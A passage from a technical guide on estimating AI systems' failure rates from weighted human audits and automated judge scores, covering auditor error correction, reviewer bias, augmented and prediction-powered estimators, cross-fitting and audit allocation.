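Suppose specialists recheck random samples of 100 failures and 1,000 sound outputs, and find that $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 0.5%. Uncertainty about $r$ alone then gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, while uncertainty about $f$ alone gives a standard error of 0.25 points. Reducing the second error to 0.05 points would require rechecking 25,000 sound outputs, over ten times as many as the team audits in total.

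*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoids this difficulty by correcting only within a preselected group where cases are common. At one case per thousand reports, almost any false-positive rate would produce more false cases than true ones. An audit team could likewise correct only the flagged outputs, where 30% are failures, but this would leave the errors with a weight of 100 uncorrected.

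### Which error rates to use

The correction uses the average $r$ and $f$ over the whole population, and auditors may err more often on some kinds of output than on others. At Pinterest, specialists typically find that false positives are borderline material. A triage rule presumably flags many borderline outputs, so auditors might wrongly fail 5% of sound flagged outputs and 0.5% of sound unflagged ones. In the example, the measured failure rate would then be 1.65%.

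If specialists rechecked all 1,675 audited sound outputs, they would find about 40 wrong verdicts, or 2.4%. This unweighted rate is too high for the same reason the naive failure rate is, and using it as $f$ makes the corrected failure rate negative. Weighting the rechecked outputs by 2 and 100 gives an $f$ of 0.56% and a corrected failure rate of 1.09%.

This is why Dobi and colleagues estimate $r$ and $f$ on a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample and weighted the same way. A collection of difficult cases assembled to train reviewers would give the wrong $f$, even if the specialists judged every case correctly.

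### Reviewers who expect a failure

The error rates may also depend on what reviewers know about how an output reached them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), people checked AI-generated video ads for scenes in which the product looked wrong. One reviewer saw the same 60 ads twice, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes as wrong when an automated judge's findings were on screen, but 19% when they were hidden.

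Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because those scenes have no independent labels. The higher figure may include errors that the reviewer accepted from the judge without checking, since one click turned a finding into a mark. But the reviewer may also have missed errors when the findings were hidden, which would make the lower figure too low. In that condition, the reviewer's median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes in the first third of the ads to 1.5 minutes in the last third, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%.

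In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who disliked AI corrected its suggested labels more often, including some that were right, while people who liked AI let more errors through. A change of reviewers could therefore change the measured failure rate.

A reviewer can notice that a queue is full of failures even without a visible flag. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms that radiologists had originally read during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Half of the women had cancer. Other radiologists then read the same images as one list, without being told how many cancers it contained.

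| | Cancers recognised | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| List with 50% cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Same list, with an AI system's readings | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised that cancer was common and lowered their threshold. The comparison is confounded, because the new readers also lacked the earlier images and biopsy history that the original readers had. Still, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 33%, and even a tenth of that increase would obscure a failure rate of 1%. The AI system, which its users had tuned for ordinary screening, partly reversed the shift.

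In the example, 30% of flagged outputs are failures, against 0.5% of unflagged ones. If reviewers check the two groups in separate queues, they might recognise 95% of the flagged failures and wrongly fail 5% of the sound flagged outputs. Among the unflagged outputs, they might recognise only 60% of the failures and wrongly fail none of the sound ones. The estimated failure rate would be 0.93%, which is close to the true rate. However, the estimated recall of the triage rule would be 69% instead of 55%, because reviewers would overlook many of the failures that the rule had also missed.

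### A field experiment on rare events

Psychologists call the tendency to overlook rare things the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce it on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. For the remaining third, the app revealed the right answer after each response. The researchers varied only two things. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others, and participants either answered yes or no or gave a probability.

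With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Feedback with 50% blasts reduced misses and increased false alarms on the same images.

Epping and colleagues also recalibrated the probabilities. They replaced each stated probability $p$ with a new one, $g(p)$, using

$$\ln\frac{g(p)}{1-g(p)}=\alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta,$$

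and chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the images with known answers. In the group whose feedback contained 20% blasts, doing this separately for each person backfired: individual misses rose to about 60%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. Averaging nine of these recalibrated answers per image left the misses at about 55%. But the averages were too low in a consistent way. Of the images with an average of roughly 30% to 40%, about three quarters really showed blasts. Recalibrating the averages themselves moved many of these above 50% and cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms still near 3%.

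A method that produces fewer wrong answers can still give a worse estimate of the rate. The original individual answers imply a measured blast rate of 20% to 25%, close to the true 20%, because misses and false alarms roughly cancel. Individual recalibration slightly reduced the number of wrong answers but implies a measured rate of about 10%. The best method, with 9% misses and 3% false alarms, implies 20.6%. At the example's failure rate of 1.09%, the same error rates would give a measured rate of nearly 4%. Feedback that contains more failures may therefore help catch dangerous outputs but distort the estimate of how many there are, unless the team also corrects for $f$.

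### The standard itself

All of this assumes that each case has a right verdict. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined how much a failure rate depends on the review standard. They studied 565 notes by AI medical scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They used AI models to search the notes for possible errors and other AI reviews to decide which to confirm. For a fifth of the notes, containing 1,295 possible errors, they compared several ways of reviewing the same material.

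| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject any claim it could defensibly reject | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the same standard, the share was 9.3% with one model and 17.8% with another. Changing the instruction had a much larger effect, raising the share from 9.3% to 79.0% with the same model and evidence.

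The table covers only AI reviewers, so it does not show how much a new instruction would change human reviewers' verdicts. Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the models' decisions. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors the models had confirmed, but also all 13 the models had rejected, so their verdicts were closer to those given under the lenient instruction. Fox and colleagues note that this could also be because clinicians asked to check an alleged error tend to accept it.

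Human reviewers can also be more lenient than an AI judge. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of shopping agents, three people judged each of 100 runs, and the majority passed 89. An AI judge that required evidence for every important claim passed 69. The failure rate was therefore 11% according to the human majority and 31% according to the AI judge. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't determine which rate to report, because it converts the auditors' rate into the rate that the reference reviewers would have found. A team that takes $r$ and $f$ from stricter specialists also adopts their definition of failure.

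### Hiding the flag and mixing the queues

The simplest remedy is to hide the flag and suspicion score until the reviewer has reached a verdict. Zhang and colleagues' software locked each person's answers before revealing the automatic labels. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) describes what can happen when the labels are visible during review. One author reviewed 90 records of AI agents at work this way and, for 67 of them, confirmed every label in a single step. The reported 100% agreement on whether the agents' answers were correct came entirely from those 67 records.

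Hiding the flag can make the reviewer's job harder, because the flag may point to the one bad step in an agent's run of several hours. The team can reveal it after the first verdict and let the reviewer look again. The estimate should use the first, blind verdict, because only flagged outputs get a second look. The second verdict can still help an engineer fix a fault.

Reviewers can guess a hidden flag if flagged outputs arrive together, so flagged and unflagged outputs also need to be mixed. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) mixed 82 flagged items with 100 others and withheld the detector's verdicts from the human reviewers. They disagreed with the detector four times, and each time a mechanical check showed that the humans had missed something, which blinding does not prevent.

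A mixed queue in the example would contain 15.4% failures. Reviewers would probably overlook fewer unflagged failures than in a queue with 0.5% failures, but they might also wrongly fail more of the sound unflagged outputs, each with a weight of 100. Mixing makes reviewers' error rates more similar across the two groups, which helps when comparing the groups, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimated failure rate more accurate.

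### Second audits and a written standard

Auditing some outputs twice, with neither auditor seeing the other's verdict, shows how consistent the verdicts are. Percentage agreement is a poor summary because it can be high even when a reviewer misses every failure. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A reviewer who misses all five and wrongly fails five safe ones still agrees with the right answers 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two experts each judged whether 908 criticisms of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8%, but kappa was only 0.28.

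The most useful second audits are of unflagged outputs that the first auditor marked as failures. In the example with an $f$ of 0.5%, there are only about ten of these, and half of those verdicts are wrong. A specialist could check all ten in an afternoon and bring the estimate back from 1.58% to 1.09%. Mixing in some outputs that passed would keep the specialist from expecting every case to be a failure. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, sending specialists the positives that most influence the estimate.

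This check cannot find failures that the first auditor passed. If auditors miss one failure in ten, the 970 unflagged outputs they passed contain an average of about 0.5 missed failures, so even rereading all of them would provide little evidence about $r$. Planting known failures in the queue would provide more, but it would also make failures more common, which may change the $r$ that the team is trying to measure.

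A majority vote of several auditors helps if their errors are mostly independent. On two of Pinterest's test sets, a majority of three human reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points below a single reviewer's. A single reviewer's rates must therefore have been at least 1.9% and 1.3%, both higher than the example's entire failure rate, though test sets probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic. Voting increases errors when most people make the same mistake. In earlier laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of cells were blasts, and a majority of seven missed even more.

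A written standard with examples of how to decide borderline cases removes some disagreements. It works best for questions such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, and less well for whether a note is complete enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations, but their agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. Adeniji and colleagues had two people judge whether agents had verified their results, without seeing any labels, and kappa was 0.29.

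A team can keep the wording of its audit standard fixed so that rewording doesn't change the measured failure rate. If it has to rewrite the standard, it can have auditors judge the same stored random sample under both versions and publish both rates.

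## Adding an automated judge's scores

People audit only 1,980 of the 100,000 outputs in the example, whereas an automated judge can score all of them. If the judge is biased, its average score gives the wrong failure rate, and collecting more scores doesn't fix this. Ao and colleagues prove that judge scores alone cannot reliably identify the better of two systems when the judge's bias may differ between them. But the audits reveal the judge's error on outputs with known audit probabilities, so weighting can estimate its error over the whole population.

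### The augmented estimator

Let $F_i$ be the judge score of output $i$, from 0 (certainly fine) to 1 (certainly a failure). The augmented estimator is the average judge score plus the weighted average of the judge's errors on audited outputs:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i-F_i).$$

This estimate has the same form as the doubly robust estimate described earlier, with the judge score in place of the outcome model. Its guarantee is stronger because the software sets the audit probabilities, so the team no longer has to estimate them.

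Suppose the judge in the example scores every flagged output 0.40 and every unflagged one 0.002.

| | Outputs | Failures according to the judge | Expected correction | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 800 | −200 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 196 | +294 | 490 |
| All | 100,000 | 996 | +94 | 1,090 |

The judge's scores alone give an estimated failure rate of 0.996%. This is close to the true rate only because two large errors nearly cancel. The correction adds 0.094 percentage points on average, which brings the average estimate to the true rate of 1.09%.

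To prove that this works for any judge, treat the scores as fixed, like the verdicts in the proof for plain weighting. The expected contribution of output $i$ is then

$$F_i+\frac{p_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i-F_i)=Y_i .$$

The score cancels, and averaging over all outputs gives the failure rate. The judge can be biased, random or backwards without biasing the estimate. But the proof assumes, besides the usual conditions on the audit probabilities, that the scores don't depend on which outputs people audited or what they found. An engineer breaks this condition by rewriting the judge's instructions until its scores match this week's audits, then using it to rescore the same week's outputs.

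### When a judge makes the estimate worse

A bad judge costs precision. If the software decides independently whether to audit each output, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i-F_i)^2 .$$

Plain weighting is the special case in which the judge passes everything, so every score is 0. Another judge therefore helps only if its squared errors, weighted in this way, add up to less than this judge's. This is difficult when failures are rare, because a judge that passes everything is then rarely wrong.

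The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 1 for flagged outputs and 99 for unflagged ones, so nearly all the variance comes from the unflagged group. The judges below all score flagged outputs 0.40 but give different scores to unflagged ones.

| Scores for unflagged outputs | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No judge (plain weighting) | 0.222 | – |
| 0.002 for all | 0.221 | 0.221 |
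| 0.10 for all | 0.369 | 0.221 |
| 1 for 392 of the 490 failures and for 975 sound outputs, 0 for the rest | 0.327 | 0.195 |
| 0.90 for 300 outputs, of which 270 are failures, and 0.002 for the rest | 0.158 | 0.158 |

The example's judge, in the second row, barely improves on plain weighting. It gives every output in a group the same score, so its scores add no information beyond the flag. If the team instead draws exactly 1,000 flagged and 980 unflagged outputs, such a judge doesn't change the estimate. If the audits find 300 failures in the flagged sample and 5 in the unflagged one, the correction is 2 × (300 − 400) + 100 × (5 − 1.96) = 104 failures. Adding that to the judge's predicted total of 996 gives 1,100 failures, the same 1.10% as before.

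The yes-or-no judge in the fourth row more than doubles the variance, even though it correctly judges 98.9% of the unflagged outputs. It catches 80% of unflagged failures and wrongly fails only 1% of sound outputs, but that still adds up to 1,073 mistakes, compared with 490 for a judge that passed everything. The last judge halves the variance because it identifies more than half of the unflagged failures with few false alarms.

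*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a similar threshold for random samples and a yes-or-no judge that is equally likely to misclassify failures and non-failures. If half of the outputs are failures, the judge helps only when its error rate is below 25%. If a tenth are failures, the limit is about 9.5%. At the example's failure rate, the same formula gives about 1.1%, which is almost equal to the failure rate.

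The last column of the table uses a remedy from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, which they call power tuning. It multiplies every judge score by a number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the judge, $\lambda=1$ uses its scores as they are, and any value fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. For the variance above, the best value is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_iF_i}{\sum_i w_iF_i^2},\qquad w_i=\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

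For the yes-or-no judge, $\lambda^*$ is 0.29. Of the 1,367 unflagged outputs that this judge marks as failures, 29% are failures, so tuning replaces an overconfident score of 1 with roughly the right probability. With tuning, the judge reduces the variance by 23% instead of doubling it.

The team has to estimate $\lambda^*$ from audits, and Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof that tuning is safe applies only to large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites an earlier finding that judge-assisted estimates can be worse than the audits alone when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 human labels before it reports judge statistics. The example has 1,980 labels, but only about five are for unflagged failures, and those five largely determine $\lambda^*$ for a yes-or-no judge. A value based on several earlier weeks would probably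 be steadier, and it would also meet the condition that this week's verdicts don't affect this week's scores.

### From missing data to active inference

Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the augmented estimator to survey statistics, where Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed in 1976 to predict everyone's answer by regression and then correct the average prediction with weighted errors from the people surveyed. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, independently developed a more general version, later known as augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), for data missing "either by design or happenstance". They also showed that the best estimator in their class has the smallest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions about the data.

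Robins and colleagues allowed for selection probabilities that are known and for ones that researchers have to model, but modeling them can produce large errors. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true mean of 210 and repeatedly estimated the mean from samples of 1,000 with about half of the values missing. With a slightly wrong outcome model, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.75 if the model of the probabilities had the right form. If that model was also slightly wrong, the typical error was 157, because a few observations with tiny estimated probabilities got enormous weights. The same outcome model without weights gave an error of only 1.72. A team that logs its audit probabilities avoids this problem because it doesn't have to model them.

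Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, applies the same correction to the predictions of any machine-learning model. It assumes a small random sample with human labels and a much larger one with predictions only. In earlier work on AIPW, the statistician usually fit the prediction model. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead allow a model whose workings and training may be unknown, as is the case with most automated judges.

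Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, dropped the requirement that every output have the same chance of being labeled. Their estimator is the formula above, and it reduces to prediction-powered inference when all the audit probabilities are equal. They set the probabilities according to the model's uncertainty (see the next section). Their variance formula has an extra term, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/N$, because they estimate the failure rate of the process that generates the outputs rather than of one particular batch. In the example, this term would raise the standard error by only about 1%.

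Ao and colleagues use the augmented estimator to choose between configurations of a service. In a test on customer support tickets with live language models, their method picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by 90%.

### Calibrating the judge on other folds

A team can use its audits to learn how often outputs with a given score, length or topic are failures, instead of multiplying all scores by one number. This produces a calibrated judge, whose scores are meant to match actual failure rates. But the proof no longer holds if the team scores an output with a model that learned from that output's verdict.

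Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model memorises the 1,980 verdicts and predicts 0 for every other output. Its error on every audited output is zero, so the correction is also zero. The estimate is then the 305 failures found divided by 100,000, or 0.31%, which is less than a third of the true rate. Milder overfitting biases the estimate less, but the model's errors are still smaller on audited outputs than on the rest.

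Cross-fitting prevents this. The team splits all outputs into, say, ten groups, called folds, without regard to which ones it audits. To score the outputs in one fold, it fits the model to the audits in the other nine, and it repeats this for every fold. With $\hat m_{-k(i)}$ for the model fitted without the fold that contains output $i$, the estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{CF}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m_{-k(i)}(X_i,F_i)+\frac{A_i}{p_i}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m_{-k(i)}(X_i,F_i)\bigr)\right],$$

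where $X_i$ is again the recorded information. Ameur and colleagues prove that this is exactly unbiased, even for a bad model, if the software decides independently whether to audit each output. Given the audits in the other folds, the prediction for output $i$ is a fixed number, and the earlier proof applies. The memorising model becomes harmless, because it has never seen the verdicts in the fold it scores. It predicts 0 for all of them, and the estimate returns to the 1.10% of plain weighting.

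If the team draws exactly 980 unflagged outputs in total, the audit selections are not independent across folds. The number of audits in nine folds determines the number in the tenth, which slightly changes the audit probabilities there. Drawing a fixed number separately within each fold avoids the problem.

Splitting the audits once, with half for fitting the model and half for the correction, is simpler than cross-fitting but wastes data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) compared the two methods for estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. Satellite images covered the whole forest, but only a few parcels of land had reliable labels from field visits. With 319 to 957 labels, cross-fitting gave narrower confidence intervals than either a single split or the labels alone. Its intervals also varied less from one random division of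 the data to another.

A calibrated judge can have the right average and still be useless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judge scores with workers' own ratings. The raw judge averages were off by 0.65 to 1.41 rating points. Calibration removed almost all of this error, but so did replacing every judge score with the average human rating from the other folds, which doesn't use the judge. A team can therefore check whether its judge is worth keeping by comparing the width of the confidence interval with and without the judge's scores.

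### Measuring a judge's error rates once

Many teams would rather not audit every new system. They measure the judge's sensitivity $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ on one labelled set, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the share of outputs that the judge marks as failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this method for language-model judges.

Even when $r$ and $f$ are right, Rogan–Gladen uses labels less efficiently than prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance when the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs. When the failure rate is 1.09%, the judge has $r$ = 80% and $f$ = 1%, and it has scored far more outputs than people have audited, their formulas give Rogan–Gladen 71% more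 variance than the audits alone. Prediction-powered inference has 11% more, and its tuned version has 37% less.

Rogan–Gladen is attractive because a team can reuse the error rates without new audits. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes such a scheme at Amazon, which tracks how much customer attention goes to products with faulty information. Human audits at the start of each cycle measure a classifier's error rates, and the company uses those rates for the rest of the cycle. Sadinle and colleagues state that the error rates must stay the same as at the start. This holds if faulty products keep showing the same signs of being faulty and sound ones keep looking the same too.

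That may be reasonable for a catalogue over a few months. It is much riskier for a new version of an AI system, since developers often train the new version specifically to change how it fails. Version C in the earlier comparison fails as often as version A, but half of the failures that the triage rule used to flag no longer look suspicious. Treat the flag as a yes-or-no judge and measure its error rates on version A: $r$ is 55.05% and $f$ is 1.415%. The rule flags 1.7% of version C's outputs, so the reused correction gives

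$$\frac{0.017-0.01415}{0.5505-0.01415}\approx 0.0053,$$

or 0.53%, half of the true 1.09%. Random audits of version C's own outputs would give 1.09% on average, because they measure the judge's errors on that version.

Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error in general. Let $r_0$ and $f_0$ be the judge's rates on the outputs used for calibration, and $r^*$ and $f^*$ its rates on the system under evaluation. In large samples, the bias is

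$$\frac{\theta\,(r^*-r_0)+(1-\theta)(f^*-f_0)}{r_0-f_0}.$$

As with human auditors, false positives do the most harm when failures are rare. If the judge has $r_0$ = 80% and $f_0$ = 1%, and $f^*$ rises to 1.5% because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style, the estimate rises from 1.09% to 1.72%. The error is larger for weak judges, because the estimate divides by $r_0 - f_0$, which is small for them.

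This can happen even if the judge treats every system fairly. The web-agent judges described earlier, for example, missed more of the successes among long runs. *Who Is the Regression About?* documents a similar pattern in job advertisements. A language model found remote jobs when a short advertisement mentioned remote work at the top, but tended to miss them when a long advertisement mentioned it once.

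### The four-agent benchmark

Ameur and colleagues tested reused error rates 250 times on a benchmark with four agents, estimating each agent's success rate. To favor the reused correction, they supplied the judge's exact error rates on the calibration runs, which eliminated sampling error in those rates. Two other methods used augmented weighting with random audits of each agent's runs. One audited all runs at the same rate, and the other varied the rate.

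| | Reused error rates | Augmented, equal audit rates | Augmented, varied audit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 0.245 | below 0.003 | below 0.003 |
| Average absolute error | 0.168 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 95% intervals that contained the truth | 1.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |

A bias of 0.245 means a success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. The reused correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of the 250 runs, whereas both audited methods usually did. Its intervals failed because they were narrow and in the wrong place, allowing for random error but not for bias.

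The cause was that the judge's accuracy depended on the kind of run and each agent produced a different mixture, so one pair of average error rates could not fit all four agents. Another method, given the judge's true error rates for every kind of run, had an average error of only 0.018. But learning those rates from data takes many labels. In a separate simulation with 48 kinds of run, Ameur and colleagues had an average error of 0.188 when they estimated the rates from 600 labelled runs, and still 0.077 with 4,800. Randomly auditing 12% of the runs under evaluation kept the error at 0.018 to 0.020 and did not require working out which features of a run affected the judge's accuracy.

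The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say a test with real agents and live judges is still needed. The low bias of the audited methods follows from the proof and should hold wherever audits are random and verdicts are correct. The bias of 0.245 is less general because it depends on how much the simulated judge's accuracy varied and how much the four agents differed. The comparison also gave the audited methods fresh human verdicts on every agent, which reusing error rates is meant to make unnecessary.

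The problem also occurs in real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, and had other models judge the answers. Judge quality, measured as $r-f$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The gap was similar for a second judge. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

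Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately on each model before sharing error rates between models. If the quality clearly differs, sharing is indefensible, but an interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The check requires human labels for every model, which reduces the amount of labeling that sharing saves. A team that randomly selects the cases to label, with known probabilities, can use those labels directly in the augmented estimator instead of sharing error rates.

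## Where to spend the audits and how precise the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one week. Its typical error depends on how many audits the team does and how it divides them between flagged and unflagged outputs. The division that finds the most failures does not give the most precise estimate of the failure rate.

### The variance of the weighted estimate

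Suppose the software decides independently whether to audit each output. A good output always adds 0 to the weighted count. A failure adds $1/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, which has variance $(1-p_i)/p_i$. Summing over all outputs gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{HT}})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\,Y_i .$$

In the example, the sum is 600 × 1 + 490 × 99 = 49,110. Its square root, 222 outputs, is the standard error of 0.22 percentage points given earlier for plain weighting. The team can't calculate the sum directly because it knows only the failures it found, but weighting their terms in the sum by $1/p_i$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. With 300 flagged and 5 unflagged failures, the estimated standard error is also 0.22 points.

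If the team instead draws a fixed number $n_h$ from each group of $N_h$ outputs, the variance is very nearly

$$\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h},$$

where $W_h=N_h/N$ is the group's share of all outputs and $r_h$ is its failure rate. With 1,000 flagged and 980 unflagged audits, the standard error is again 0.22 points, and about 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged outputs. A simple random sample of 1,980 outputs would give 0.23 points. More than half of the audits went to suspicious outputs, and they bought almost no precision.

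A standard error of 0.22 points makes it hard to tell whether the system has changed. For an 80% chance of detecting a change between two weeks at the 5% significance level, the true failure rate must change by about $2.8\times\sqrt2\times0.22$, or 0.87 points, which is four fifths of the rate. Dobi and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to plan Pinterest's measurements. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, averaged over seven days, they expect to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%.

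### Neyman allocation

To find the best division, consider the value of one more audit. Write $S_h=\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$ for the standard deviation of the verdicts in group $h$. The part of the variance that the team can influence is the sum of $(W_hS_h)^2/n_h$, so one more audit in group $h$ reduces it by about $(W_hS_h/n_h)^2$. With 1,000 flagged and 980 unflagged audits, an extra unflagged audit reduces the variance 59 times as much as an extra flagged one. The team should therefore move audits to the unflagged group until an extra audit is worth the same in both. At that point $W_hS_h/n_h$ is equal across groups, which means

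$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_k N_kS_k}.$$

This is Neyman allocation. The standard deviation is 0.458 for flagged outputs and 0.071 for unflagged ones. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 917 and 6,912, so the flagged group should get 12% of the audits.

| Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Standard error (points) | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 0.221 | 305 |
| 500 | 1,480 | 0.182 | 157 |
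| 232 (Neyman) | 1,748 (Neyman) | 0.173 | 78 |
| 40 (proportional) | 1,940 (proportional) | 0.211 | 22 |

The original plan would need about 60% more audits to match the Neyman plan's precision. It is also slightly less precise than dividing the audits in proportion to group size.

The Neyman plan sends 88% of the audits to unflagged outputs, even though only one in 200 of them is a failure, because there are 49 times as many of them as flagged outputs and they contain 45% of the failures. A single flagged output is still much more uncertain than a single unflagged one, so the plan gives each flagged output an audit probability of 0.116 and each unflagged one 0.018. That is a ratio of 6.5, compared with 50 in the original plan. When failures are rare, the best audit probability is roughly proportional to the square root of the chance of failure, so an output that is 60 times as likely to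 fail should have six to eight times the audit probability.

The formula requires the failure rates the team is trying to measure, but a rough guess is enough, perhaps from a small pilot. If the team's guess for the unflagged failure rate were off by a factor of four in either direction, the standard error would be 0.178 points instead of 0.173. With the augmented estimator, the formula uses the typical size of the judge's error instead of $S_h$.

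### Intervals that rest on a handful of failures

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Under the original plan, it would contain the true rate in only about 89% of weeks, because the estimated standard error depends on the same few unflagged failures as the estimate. When reviewers happen to find fewer of these failures, the estimate falls and also looks more precise. If they find two instead of five, the estimate is 0.80% plus or minus 0.28 points, so the interval ends at 1.08%, just below the true rate of 1.09%.

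An exact interval for the unflagged count avoids most of this. Five failures in 980 audits are consistent with a failure rate between about 0.17% and 1.19%, or roughly 160 to 1,160 unflagged failures. Adding the 600 flagged failures, whose uncertainty is small in comparison, gives an overall rate between 0.8% and 1.8%. The usual formula gives 0.7% to 1.5%.

The problem is worst when the unflagged audits find no failures. The variance formula then counts only the flagged failures, and the team would report a failure rate of 0.60% with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. But a sample can easily contain no failures when the failure rate is low. By the rule of three, the unflagged failure rate could still be as high as 3/980, or 0.31%, which is about 300 failed outputs. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9%, and the triage rule's recall as low as 67%.

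In the example, with 490 unflagged failures, the audit sample would contain no failures in less than 1% of weeks, but for a safer system with 98, this would happen in more than a third of weeks. Lowering the upper limit on unflagged failures from 300 to 100 takes about 3,000 audits without a failure, and lowering it to 10 takes about 25,000. A company that wants to claim its triage rule misses almost no failures therefore has to audit a large share of what the rule passed.

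### Large weights

So far every unflagged output has had the same audit probability. Suppose a team saves effort by lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0005 for the 10,000 least suspicious outputs, which contain 20 failures. This saves 95 audits, but each of the 20 failures now has a weight of 2,000, so each one that is audited adds 2 percentage points to the estimate.

In 99 weeks out of 100, reviewers find none of these failures, and the estimate is too low by 0.02 points, which is hardly noticeable. In the remaining week, the failure rate appears to have tripled. The errors cancel on average, as the proof shows, but saving 5% of the audits raises the variance of the estimate by 77% and its standard error from 0.22 to 0.30 points.

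A common warning sign is the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted audits that would give about the same precision. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula that needs only the weights $w_i$ of the audited outputs:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 1,000 weights of 2 and 980 weights of 100, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,020, about half of the 1,980 audits. But a simple random sample would need about 2,170 audits to match the plan's actual precision. The formula underestimates the precision here because it assumes that verdicts vary equally at every weight. The heavily weighted verdicts come from unflagged outputs, and their variance is less than half that of the whole population. Kish's formula is useful for spotting extreme weights, but the standard error measures a failure rate's precision better.

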